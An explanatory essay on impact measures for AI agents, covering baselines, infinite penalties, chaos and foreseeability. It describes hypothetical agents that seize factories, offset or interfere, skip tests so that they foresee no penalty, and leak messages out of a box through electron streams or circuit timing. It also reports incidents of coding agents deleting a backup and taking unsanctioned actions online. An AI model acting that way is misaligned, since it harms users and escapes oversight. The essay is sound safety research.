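# Impact measures for AI agents: defining "no significant effect" when every answer changes what people do

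## Why limit an agent's effects instead of listing what it must not do

An impact measure is a number for how far an AI agent's behaviour changes the world, compared with a baseline such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. AI safety researchers proposed such measures to restrain agents that do their job too thoroughly. The designer multiplies the number by a weight and subtracts the result, called the penalty, from what the agent gains by doing its task. If two plans both complete the task, the agent then prefers the one that disturbs less of everything else. This requires definitions of "doing nothing" and "disturbs", and both have proved difficult to write. They are hardest to write for an AI that only answers questions, because a useful answer changes what people do.

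### Agents, policies and side effects

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and picks actions. For example, a robot might be in a room of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It has to get from the top left square to the top right, and a vase stands on the square between them. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, which here means the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. There are eleven states, because the robot can be on any of the six squares if the vase is broken but only five if it is whole. An action is what the robot does in one step, such as moving to a neighbouring square or staying put. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. One policy takes the robot along the top row in two moves and breaks the vase, while another takes it around the vase along the bottom row in four moves and leaves the vase whole.

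A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent ranks its plans by expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. A plan with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 9. Machine-learning papers more often use the term "reward" for the points an agent collects step by step, but the logic is much the same.

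Suppose the robot's designer awards 10 points for reaching the far corner and deducts one per move. The straight route, through the vase, earns 8 points and the detour earns 6, so the robot breaks the vase. The breakage is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is no part of its task, and it doesn't lower the robot's score because the designer never mentioned vases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) also uses the example of a cleaning robot and a vase, and explains why this is the normal case. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives all the others no weight, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage at the task.

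### The trouble with prohibitions

The standard illustration is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom will not stop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, retells the story with the broom as a computer program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The score might be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Soares finds two faults in it. It leaves out everything else the apprentice cares about, presumably including a dry floor. It also gives the program a reason to keep adding water, even though the score can never exceed 1. When the program calculates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, another bucket would still raise that probability slightly, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might be read strictly. The score includes no penalty for fetching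 more water, so the broom keeps fetching it and causes a flood.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) argues that a list of prohibited harms must keep growing with an AI's power, because each new ability makes possible harms that the earlier clauses did not cover. An AI could filter spam in an account by shutting down the internet, or cure a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. The designer can add a clause against killing people, but a more capable AI also needs clauses against imprisoning them and against reducing their happiness or liberty. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about household objects. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but an agent could damage many other things, from electrical sockets to walls, and it may not be feasible to identify them all.

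Besides being long, a complete list would depend on what people value, which nobody has managed to write down in full. An incomplete list is dangerous because it permits whatever its writer forgot. Suppose a very capable AI is told to paint all cars pink. It could release microscopic painting machines that keep copying themselves even after the last car is painted. Someone writing rules for a paint job would be unlikely to think of prohibiting this. A general rule against changing more than the job requires would count against the plan even if nobody had foreseen it, provided that the measure of change registers it. If such a rule errs, it should err towards making the agent do too little.

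The hope behind impact measures is that "change little" is a much simpler idea than "do nothing bad", simple enough to define mathematically or to teach from a manageable number of examples. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons for this hope. Side effects are similar across very different jobs. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects are also likely to be bad on average, because they disturb a world people have already arranged partly to suit themselves.

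But this approach may be less simple than it seems. The owners of the pink cars will notice the colour, and some will complain. The person who gave the order presumably accepts these effects, whereas nobody accepts the runaway machines. Telling the two cases apart seems to require some knowledge of what people want. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed and tested several of these measures, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. If she is right, a designer would still have to include some human preferences, though perhaps far fewer than a complete list of harms would require.

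*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer, by giving them harmless requests in settings with something nearby that they ought to leave alone. When casually asked to tidy up a folder of five files, three of four products deleted a backup that held the only copy of a set of production credentials. When the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, one product, Claude Code, overstepped in none of the paired scenarios. When the researchers removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. A written boundary can therefore work very well, but users rarely write one, as Qu and colleagues point out, and the people who drafted the boundaries in these scenarios already knew what the agent had to leave alone.

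### Task value minus penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form of a low-impact agent's utility function as

U = u − μR

Here u is the value of the task (clips made, spam filtered), R is the impact measure, and μ is a positive number that sets how much impact counts against the task. The penalty is μR. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) applies the same form at each step. The agent receives its task reward minus a weighted measure of how far the current state deviates from a baseline state. In the six-square room, any penalty above 2 points for breaking the vase makes the detour the better route.

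Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalizing an agent's effects to forbidding all changes above a certain size, and they explain why with the example of an omelette. Making one requires breaking eggs, which can't be undone. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would therefore prevent the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small gain from taking a shorter path does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

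Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have a fixed maximum and want a value close to it to be fairly easy to reach. They set no maximum for R. The imaginary paperclip maker in Armstrong's earlier paper, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), shows why. Its utility rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Let u be the number of clips divided by 1,000, with a maximum of 1, and let the agent choose between three plans, with figures invented for illustration.

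| Plan | Expected u | R | U with μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run one machine for a day | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Seize every nearby factory, with guards and spare machines | 0.9999 | 50 | −4.0001 |

The single machine might break down, so its expected value is 0.95 rather than 1. Seizing the factories has an expected value of 0.9999, so an agent without a penalty seizes them. The broom fetches the extra bucket for the same reason. With μ at 0.1, the takeover incurs a penalty of 5 points and gains only about 0.05, so the agent runs the one machine.

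In this example, a wide range of weights works: the agent follows the intended plan for any μ between 0.001 and 9.5. Below that range, the penalty is too weak and the agent again chooses the takeover. Above it, the penalty for even one machine exceeds the value of its clips, so the agent does nothing.

The ceiling on u makes this possible. No plan can beat the single machine by more than 0.05 in task value, so at μ = 0.1 every plan with an R above 0.6 scores lower overall, including plans that nobody has thought of. Without the ceiling, a plan that yields a billion clips would have a task value of one million. Even with an R of 50,000, its penalty would be only 5,000, so it would easily outscore the single machine. A larger μ would only raise the number of clips needed for such a plan to score higher, unless R grew at least as fast as the number of clips.

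The second requirement, that a near-maximum score be easy to reach, also limits how much impact a higher score can justify. If the single machine could score only 0.2, a rival plan with an R as high as 8 could still have the better total. If R had a ceiling, further damage would add no penalty once the agent had reached it.

The table depends on somebody being able to assign 0.1 to one plan and 50 to another. Most research on impact measures since 2012 concerns how to compute these numbers.

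### From oracles to office software

The idea grew out of arguments about oracles. An oracle is an AI system intended only to answer questions; the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a conversation he had often had, in which someone proposes an oracle and, when pressed about side effects, suggests giving it the goal of affecting the world only through its answers. He replied that no physical machine can meet that condition. In a 2012 post, Armstrong replaced "no effect" with a quantity, the difference between the futures the AI predicts with and without its own activity, and asked readers for help with the mathematics. One commenter answered that an AI told to minimise a huge penalty over the whole world would have reason to exert a lot of power. Armstrong and Levinstein then worked out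 several candidate definitions of R in a paper that later work cites as 2017. Amodei and colleagues introduced the problem to mainstream machine learning in 2016 under the name "impact regularizer". From 2018, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested rival measures on simple learning agents in small simulated worlds made of squares, and they present these tests as a proof of concept.

Agents now act outside their assigned scope in much messier settings than these. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had deliberately made the test permissive and had misconfigured the prompt in some runs. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

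Ordinary office work produces milder cases more often. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked which email or meeting the user meant. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included unauthorised changes. The benchmark records whether a change was authorised but not how large or harmful it was, so although it shows that side effects are common, it doesn't show that an impact measure would catch them.

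In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do one another favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty on favours that harmed the absent team cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin. The experimenters had picked out the harm beforehand, and penalising a specific harm is much easier than penalising change in general.

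## No effect at all: heat, gravity and chaos

The simplest rule against change in general would forbid all of it. *Dreams of Friendliness* describes an oracle proposal of this kind, in which the AI assigns infinite negative utility to any effect it has on the world, apart from talking to its programmers through an approved channel. Designers don't have to list harms or decide which changes matter. They also don't have to choose a weight μ, since no task value can outweigh an infinite penalty.

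Yudkowsky's argument that no machine could obey this rule goes like this:

1. An AI runs on a computer, so its thinking moves matter and energy around.
2. Some of that movement affects things outside the computer, and no casing can prevent this completely.
3. Tiny disturbances grow into large ones in chaotic systems such as the weather.
4. Every action open to the AI therefore has effects outside the approved channel, and some of them may become large.
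5. If every action breaks the rule, the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another.

An agent breaks a rule against having any effect at all if it displaces a single atom. Ignoring effects too small to notice would not fix the rule, because chaos can amplify them into large ones.

### Computing moves matter and gives off heat

Yudkowsky's examples are the electrons flowing through transistors and the moving parts of a hard drive. Their gravity pulls on everything around them, and walls don't block it. He claims that a spinning drive can shift things outside the room by whole neutron diameters. He gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible. If 10 grams of machinery inside the drive move 1 centimetre towards an object a metre away, Newton's law of gravitation implies that the object's acceleration towards the drive rises by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second squared.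 If the machinery stays there for one second and nothing holds the object in place, the object ends up about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres from where it would have been, which is about four times the width of a neutron.

Heat is a more familiar effect, and a much larger one. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a lower limit on the heat a computer gives off when it erases information. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) states the limit for one bit as

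Q ≥ kT ln 2

Here Q is the heat, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested this limit with a one-bit memory made of a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat settled at Landauer's limit.

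Real computers give off far more heat than this. A server that draws 500 watts turns nearly all of that power into heat, about 500 joules every second. At Landauer's limit, that would be enough to erase about 1.7 × 10²³ bits per second.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so it doesn't prove that all computing must give off heat. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which an electric charge crossed a resistor without erasing known information, and the energy lost could be much less than kT ln 2. Some critics argue that even erasure could, in principle, avoid this heat loss. But a computer that gave off almost no heat would still have to move charges, and that movement only has to change something outside the computer slightly for the argument against the zero-effect rule to hold.

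### Small disturbances grow

The imaginary proposer in *Dreams of Friendliness* objects that nobody cares about a neutron's width. Yudkowsky replies that the effect is as real as a cannon shot, and that people overlook it only because it is too small to see. He adds that it may not stay small, because the weather is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting points keeps multiplying until the outcomes are very different.

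Meteorologists describe this growth by its doubling time, the time a small difference takes to become twice as large. Edward Lorenz made the first systematic study in 1965, using a model that represented the whole atmosphere with 28 numbers. Small errors in wind or temperature doubled in about four days on average. Later estimates are mostly shorter. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) credits Lorenz with a theoretical maximum of two days for large weather systems and reports doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models. These studies are about forecasting errors, but a difference that a machine makes to the atmosphere grows in the same way.

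Suppose a disturbance starts at 10⁻²⁰ of its full size, roughly the ratio of a neutron's width to that of a storm 100 kilometres across. It reaches full size after about 66 doublings, because 2⁶⁶ is close to 10²⁰. At two days per doubling, that takes about 133 days. If the machine's initial disturbance were a thousand times smaller, reaching full size would take only ten more doublings, or 20 more days.

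The real figure is probably much shorter. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, point out that the doubling time depends on the size of the disturbance. Early models of the whole atmosphere gave about five days, but for a thunderstorm it is a few minutes, so the figure for large weather systems is only an upper limit. A disturbance the width of a neutron starts at the smallest scales, where growth is fastest. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) collects several estimates, ranging from 7 to about 14 days, of how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather even with almost perfect measurements. On those figures, a server switched on today could change which storms form next month.

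The effects also spread beyond the weather. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong gives the example of a plant in his back garden. If it belonged to another species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes, the time light takes to get there. He adds that the same would be true if he had merely thought of the plant's right name instead of a wrong one.

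### When every plan gets the same penalty

In an expected-utility calculation, multiplying any probability above zero by minus infinity gives minus infinity. If every plan has some effect outside the approved channel, then giving a correct answer, giving a wrong answer and burning down the building all have an expected utility of minus infinity.

The agent is supposed to choose the plan with the highest score, but no plan scores higher than the rest. What it does next depends on details of its programming that nobody meant to be important. For example, a program that keeps the first plan unless a later one scores higher would carry out whichever plan came first. Yudkowsky suspects that people who propose infinite penalties think of them as an exclamation mark at the end of an order to a human employee. An employee would take the exclamation mark as emphasis and work out what the order must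 have meant, but nothing in the agent's calculation could do this.

A large finite penalty fails in another way. The paperclip maker in the earlier example could do nothing, run one machine for a day or seize every nearby factory. Suppose its impact measure R has a maximum of 50, and every plan scores 50 because it disturbs the whole atmosphere.

| Plan | Expected u | U when R distinguishes the plans (μ = 0.1) | U when R is 50 for every plan (μ = 0.1) |
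|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Run one machine for a day | 0.95 | 0.94 | −4.05 |
| Seize every nearby factory | 0.9999 | −4.0001 | −4.0001 |

In the last column, the takeover has the highest score. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves their order unchanged, so the agent behaves as it would without a penalty. A larger μ doesn't help, because it also lowers every score by the same amount.

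A measure that counts the things an action affects gives every plan the same maximum score, because the agent's gravity affects everything around it. Measuring the size of each change may work better, but in a chaotic system the sizes also level off.

Granero Belinchon and colleagues observed this levelling-off in air moving through a wind tunnel. They searched 1,000 seconds of speed measurements, taken at a single point 25,000 times per second, for moments when the speed had just followed almost the same course. They then compared what happened after each. At first, the speeds stayed closest together after the closest matches. About a third of a second later, the gap between the speeds no longer depended on how close the match had been. On average, it had reached the value expected for two unrelated moments.

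A wind tunnel is far simpler than the atmosphere, but the same problem would arise if R compared next year's weather with and without the agent. The waste heat from the agent's server would get about the same penalty as a deliberate attempt to create a storm. Once the agent had incurred the full penalty for changing next year's weather, it would have no reason to avoid steering a storm towards a particular city.

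A designer could try to break the tie by assigning doing nothing an R of zero. In the table, doing nothing would then score 0 and beat both alternatives, so the agent would never do any work. In the discussion beneath *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky also worried that an AI that always chose what officially counted as doing nothing could still vary the radiation from its circuits or the timing of its display. If the definition ignored those differences, the AI could use them to pursue its other goals.

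### Ignoring effects that are too small

Setting a minimum size below which an effect doesn't count could let an oracle send messages out of its box. A single stray electron leaving the box is harmless, and it would be absurd to treat its escape as a breach. But a deliberate stream of electrons could carry a message, and a limit on the size of each separate effect would let the whole stream through, because each electron in it is just like the stray one.

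A limit on the total doesn't distinguish the two cases either. A server may give off 500 watts of heat, while a mobile phone can reach the nearest mast with less than one watt, so a limit that permits the server's heat would also permit a hidden radio transmitter. And because of chaos, an effect that is below the limit when it leaves the box may be enormous a few months later.

The electron stream is dangerous because the AI has chosen its timing and direction to bring about a result, so the number of electrons and their energy don't measure the danger.

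### Why early tests could miss the problem

If every action maxes out an impact measure, the penalty can't affect which action the agent chooses. This flaw may be hard to spot in a weak agent, because the agent calculates the penalty using a simple model of the world, in which some actions may fall short of the maximum.

Suppose the robot in the six-square room loses 3 points for every object it affects. As before, the straight route is worth 8 points and breaks the vase, while the detour is worth 6 and leaves it whole. The vase is the only object in the robot's model, and in that model it changes only if the robot drives into it. The straight route scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the detour scores 6, so the robot takes the detour, and its designers conclude that the penalty works.

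A later version of the robot has the same penalty but a more complete model of physics. The model contains 1,000 objects, and the robot correctly calculates that its motors will disturb all of them through heat and gravity on either route. The straight route now scores 8 − 3,000 = −2,992 and the detour scores 6 − 3,000 = −2,994, so the robot drives through the vase. The room is the same, and the robot's choice changed only because its model now includes effects it was already having.

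This failure would be especially dangerous because greater capability causes it. The penalty would work while the agent was too weak to do much harm and might not fail until the agent was too capable for anyone to switch off.

Testing the measure on a more detailed model would help, but only with details somebody knows about. Yudkowsky argues that people see the world as a set of objects and noteworthy events, and that a more capable mind might divide it up differently. People once didn't know that they were made of cells. An AI far more capable than any person might track every cell in the solar system. It might also discover parts of nature that its designers had never heard of, and they could hardly have checked in advance how the measure would treat those.

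### Counting only foreseeable effects

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the main reply to the argument from chaos in the 2012 discussion. Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI with an impact penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its chaotic effects and force the world back onto its expected path. Christiano answered that the AI could do nothing instead. If its task is worth at most 1, it won't accept an expected penalty above 1, so the measure only has to assign the nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1. But this works only if doing nothing, or something modest, has a penalty close to zero, and chaos seems to rule that out.

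Christiano's solution was to penalize changes in the agent's probabilities instead of changes in the world. The agent estimates the probability of a future event, such as a storm over Dhaka next March, if it moves its electrons one way, and again if it moves them another way. The choice may decide whether the storm comes, but the agent has no idea which choice leads to which result, so its two estimates are nearly equal and the penalty is nearly zero. A foreseeable effect, in this sense, is a change in the probabilities the agent assigns to future events. Christiano compared this to tossing a coin tomorrow, where what he does today hardly changes the odds, however much he knows about the world.

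He illustrated the point with a mathematical function called exclusive-or. Each input is either 0 or 1, and the function gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input always changes the result, so no system could be more sensitive to small disturbances. Suppose that this function, applied to 100 inputs, determines whether a storm occurs. The agent controls one input and can guess each of the other 99 with 90% confidence.

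Start with one of those 99. The agent's guess is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, a margin of 0.8. With two inputs, the agent predicts their combined effect correctly if both guesses are right or both are wrong, because two errors cancel out. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of a wrong prediction is 0.18, so the margin is 0.64, or 0.8². Every further input multiplies the margin by 0.8 again. For all 99 it is

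0.8⁹⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The storm's probability shifts by this same amount when the agent flips its own input, from slightly below 50% to slightly above it, or the reverse. If even one of the other inputs is a fair coin toss, its margin is zero and the probability doesn't shift at all. Flipping the agent's input always changes whether the storm happens, but it barely changes the storm's probability.

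The weather isn't an exclusive-or, but Christiano thought the argument needed only an outcome that is sensitive to many inputs, with a little independent uncertainty about each. Another commenter objected that this "background probability" reflects only the agent's ignorance, since physics determines whether the storm comes. That may be right about physics, but it doesn't refute the proposal, which is deliberately defined in terms of the agent's beliefs. An agent can only aim at results it can predict to some extent, so a penalty on foreseeable effects should cover what the agent does on purpose, which a limit on size failed to do. For example, a stray electron doesn't change any probability the agent can estimate, but a stream of electrons carrying instructions to a distant receiver does.

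In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong specifies that the AI should estimate the probability of an outcome with its activity, estimate it again without that activity, and only then subtract. It should not directly estimate how different the two worlds will be.

Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of 100 towns, and the AI's activity changes which one in a way nobody can predict. Each town has a 1% chance of being hit whether or not the AI is active, so the difference between the two probabilities is zero for every town. But if the AI estimates how much the two worlds differ, it finds a 99% chance that the storm hits a different town in each, and on average the fates of 1.98 towns differ. A penalty based on this second calculation would bring back the problem of chaos, because the AI can predict that its activity makes a big difference but not what the difference is.

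One of Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions has this difficulty. It asks the AI to estimate how different an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would find the two worlds. They acknowledge that such a reasoner might always be able to detect whether the AI had been on.

The same paper gives a more everyday example. On the day of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the choice of breakfast should not count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. It doesn't count as high impact on Christiano's measure. If, before breakfast, the AI gave Alice a 50% chance of winning whichever food it served, its choice had no foreseeable effect on the result.

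Now suppose the AI knew that this man's vote would be decisive and that apricots would probably win it for Alice. It might estimate her chance of winning at 90% if he eats apricots and 10% if he eats biscuits. The breakfast and the winner are the same as before, but the foreseeable effect is now 80 percentage points. This seems right, because an AI that knew so much would be choosing the winner.

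### Where foreseeability falls short

The exclusive-or argument covers consequences that pass through many independent uncertainties, but some consequences don't. In the 2012 discussion, a commenter called Wedrifid gave the example of researchers asking an oracle whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. The oracle works out that answering "yes" amounts to proving a theorem, which leads to a new understanding of some detail of physics and then to a new technology for producing energy. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show the researchers that the question was important. Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid on the example and argued that a single predictable chain like this was enough to cause a problem. According to the reply to the argument from chaos, an ordinary action would have almost no foreseeable effect, but the oracle can foresee a huge effect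 from a one-word answer.

Christiano didn't claim that his reply covered such cases. The penalty he was defending counted only effects in the first hour, and people would read the answer after that. He said he had stayed in the debate only to show that the chaotic effects of moving electrons were no obstacle to penalising an AI for leaving its box. He was more sceptical than Armstrong that a notion of impact could also let an AI do useful work. His reply seems to answer the objections about waste heat and gravity, but it doesn't address how an answer affects its readers.

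Measuring beliefs also risks excusing harm when the agent doesn't know the details. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will kill about 10 people in a city of a million, and it can't tell which ones. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.001 percentage points, so a measure based on the largest change in any one person's prospects would be close to zero. A measure that also included the number of deaths would be high, because the probability that at least five people die of this poison rises from zero to about 97%. Whether the poisoning counts as a significant effect therefore depends on which events the designer includes. Coarse graining makes that choice by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables.

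A longer list doesn't help if the agent is ignorant of the harm itself. Suppose a lake has a 50% chance of a toxic algal bloom this summer, and an additive will either certainly cause the bloom or certainly prevent it, which the agent considers equally likely. If the agent pours the additive in, its estimate of the probability of a bloom stays at 50%, so it foresees no effect and incurs no penalty. If it tests the additive first, it will learn which case is true, and pouring it in will then raise or lower the probability by 50 percentage points. An agent that wants to use the additive therefore has a reason to skip the test. Christiano conceded that a penalty defined by an agent's beliefs has serious problems, including how designers would get access to those beliefs and whether the resulting system would be stable, but he thought it unclear whether such problems were fatal.

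A more capable agent can also foresee more. In the exclusive-or example, the agent can learn more about the other 99 inputs while the physical system stays the same.

| Agent's confidence about each of the other 99 inputs | Shift in the storm's probability when the agent flips its own input |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.82 |

An action that has no measurable impact for the first agent has a very large impact for the third. Armstrong and Levinstein treat an AI's limitations as an advantage. If the AI can't predict an event precisely, it will give that event similar probabilities whether or not the AI was switched on. This helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones, though the advantage shrinks as the AI improves.

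For the weather, the decline may not go far. If errors always doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by 20 days. But *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* cites evidence that errors grow much faster when they are very small, so the extra precision would gain much less. If so, the atmosphere itself limits forecasts to one or two weeks, for an AI as much as for a human forecaster. Nobody has established a similar limit for elections, stock markets or the uses of a theorem. In those areas, a more capable agent would be most likely to foresee large effects from its ordinary actions.

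Armstrong wrote in the 2012 discussion that if an AI could trace its chaotic effects on even one of the measured quantities, it would find a large penalty on every output except the empty one, so it would give the empty one. The AI would then be useless, though probably harmless. This depends on the empty output having no penalty, even though the computer also gives off heat when producing it.

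## What "doing nothing" means: the choice of baseline

Whether an empty output has a penalty of zero depends on the baseline, the state or course of events with which the designer compares the AI's effects. An empty output is an example of a null action, an action defined as doing nothing. In simulated worlds, the null action is usually an instruction to stay put. Krakovna and colleagues assume it has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step.

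Two agents with the same task and the same measure of change can behave quite differently if their designers chose different baselines.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the state of the world when the agent begins its task. This baseline stays fixed, so an agent that works for a year compares the world on each day of that year with the world as it was at the start.

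Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the world with one in which the AI was never successfully switched on. They use conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a storm given that the AI is off, which make sense only if the AI might be off. So they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI switches on, and not-X is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The impact measure R compares the probabilities of future events given X with their probabilities given not-X. The probability of an event given not-X doesn't depend on how likely not-X is, so the designers can make a blocked signal extremely rare and be almost certain of getting a working AI.

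The random event can also come later in the process. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, one AI writes the program for a second AI, and the random event may erase that program before it runs. In the discussion underneath, Christiano described a version in which the AI runs either way and a random switch decides whether its actions do anything. The comparison then excludes most of the computer's waste heat, because the computer is running in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with a similar difficulty by putting the AI in a sealed box. They use the box to hide whether the AI is on, rather than to contain it, so that the AI affects people only through its decisions and not through its existence.

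A third baseline is inaction from the start of the task. After ten steps, the agent compares the actual state with the state that ten null actions would have produced. Unlike the starting state, this baseline changes as people and natural processes change the world. It also differs from a world in which the AI never turned on, because people may react differently to an AI that is on but idle than to one that failed to start.

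Stepwise inaction compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that moment, and takes everything the agent has already done as given. After ten steps, the baseline is the state that would have resulted from the agent's first nine actions followed by one null action.

In its plain form, this baseline misses delayed harm. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole, so little seems to have changed. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also have led to a broken vase, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues correct this with inaction rollouts, which simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. They run one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compare the two. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent receives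 the penalty when it lets go. All the results for stepwise inaction below include this correction.

### A sushi dish, a vase and a door

In one of the simulated worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it reaches the end. A robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. The researchers scored robots from 0 for removing the dish to 1 for leaving it alone. A robot with no impact penalty scored 0.8.

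The researchers then tried three kinds of penalty with the starting state as the baseline. With two of them, the score fell to 0. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the robot kept the world closer to its starting state by preventing the person from getting it. This is interference, or stopping changes that would have happened without the agent. The third kind of penalty measured only how hard it would be to return to the starting state. The robot couldn't return to that state whatever it did, so this penalty was always at its maximum and made no difference. With inaction from the start or stepwise inaction as the baseline, the robot left the dish alone under all three kinds of penalty, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

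In the second world, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. Without a penalty, the robot nearly always did this and then left the vase alone, scoring 0.98. When the baseline was inaction from the start, five of the eight versions of the penalty made the robot take the vase off, collect its points and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, which the penalty penalizes at every step. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, because the robot acts again to cancel an effect it has already had.

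Two of the other three versions counted only irreversible changes. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so under those two the robot had no penalty to offset. The third gave mixed results. Stepwise inaction worked with all eight versions. It penalises the rescue once, when the robot collects its reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would not cancel any penalty. The starting state also worked with all eight, because the vase was whole at the start.

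In both worlds, a penalty with the wrong baseline made a fairly well-behaved robot behave badly. A designer who adds a penalty as a precaution can't assume it will do no harm.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to go from a house to a shop and must open the door to leave. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. To use invented figures, suppose that reaching the shop earns 10 points, breaking the vase subtracts 3, and taking the time to close the door subtracts 1.

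With inaction from the start as the baseline, the robot compares the house with one in which the door stayed shut. Leaving the door open scores 10 − 3 = 7 and closing it scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot closes it. With stepwise inaction, the robot incurs the penalty of 3 when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the inaction rollout from that moment. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so letting it break adds no further penalty. Closing the door can't recover the 3 points, so leaving it open scores 7 and closing it scores 6 at most. A heavier penalty doesn't help. If the penalty for a broken vase were 12 points, the robot would either stay at home or, once outside, still have no reason to close the door.

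| Baseline | Vase the robot should rescue | Sushi someone is waiting to eat | Door open to the wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Rescues it and leaves it safe | Takes the dish (interference) | Closes the door |
| AI never switched on | Rescues it, then puts it back (offsetting) | Leaves the dish | Closes the door |
| Inaction from the start | Rescues it, then puts it back (offsetting) | Leaves the dish | Closes the door |
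| Stepwise inaction | Rescues it and leaves it safe | Leaves the dish | Leaves the door open |

The table shows the behaviour each baseline encourages when the penalty is sensitive enough to register the change. Nobody ran the second row as an experiment. It matches the third because no one in these tiny worlds reacts to whether the robot is on. The door entries also come from reasoning, not simulation. No baseline gives the wanted result in all three columns.

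### Testing for interference

The 2020 paper also gives a formal test for interference incentives. The designer removes the task reward, leaving only the score meant to discourage side effects. If any policy then earns more than a default policy such as doing nothing, the score gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

Krakovna and colleagues applied the test to a score that rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In a world with two states, doing nothing might move the agent from the first to the second with no way back. Staying in the first state keeps both within reach, so the agent has a reason to resist the change. When the agent values a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, as is typical, it stops resisting only if future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first.

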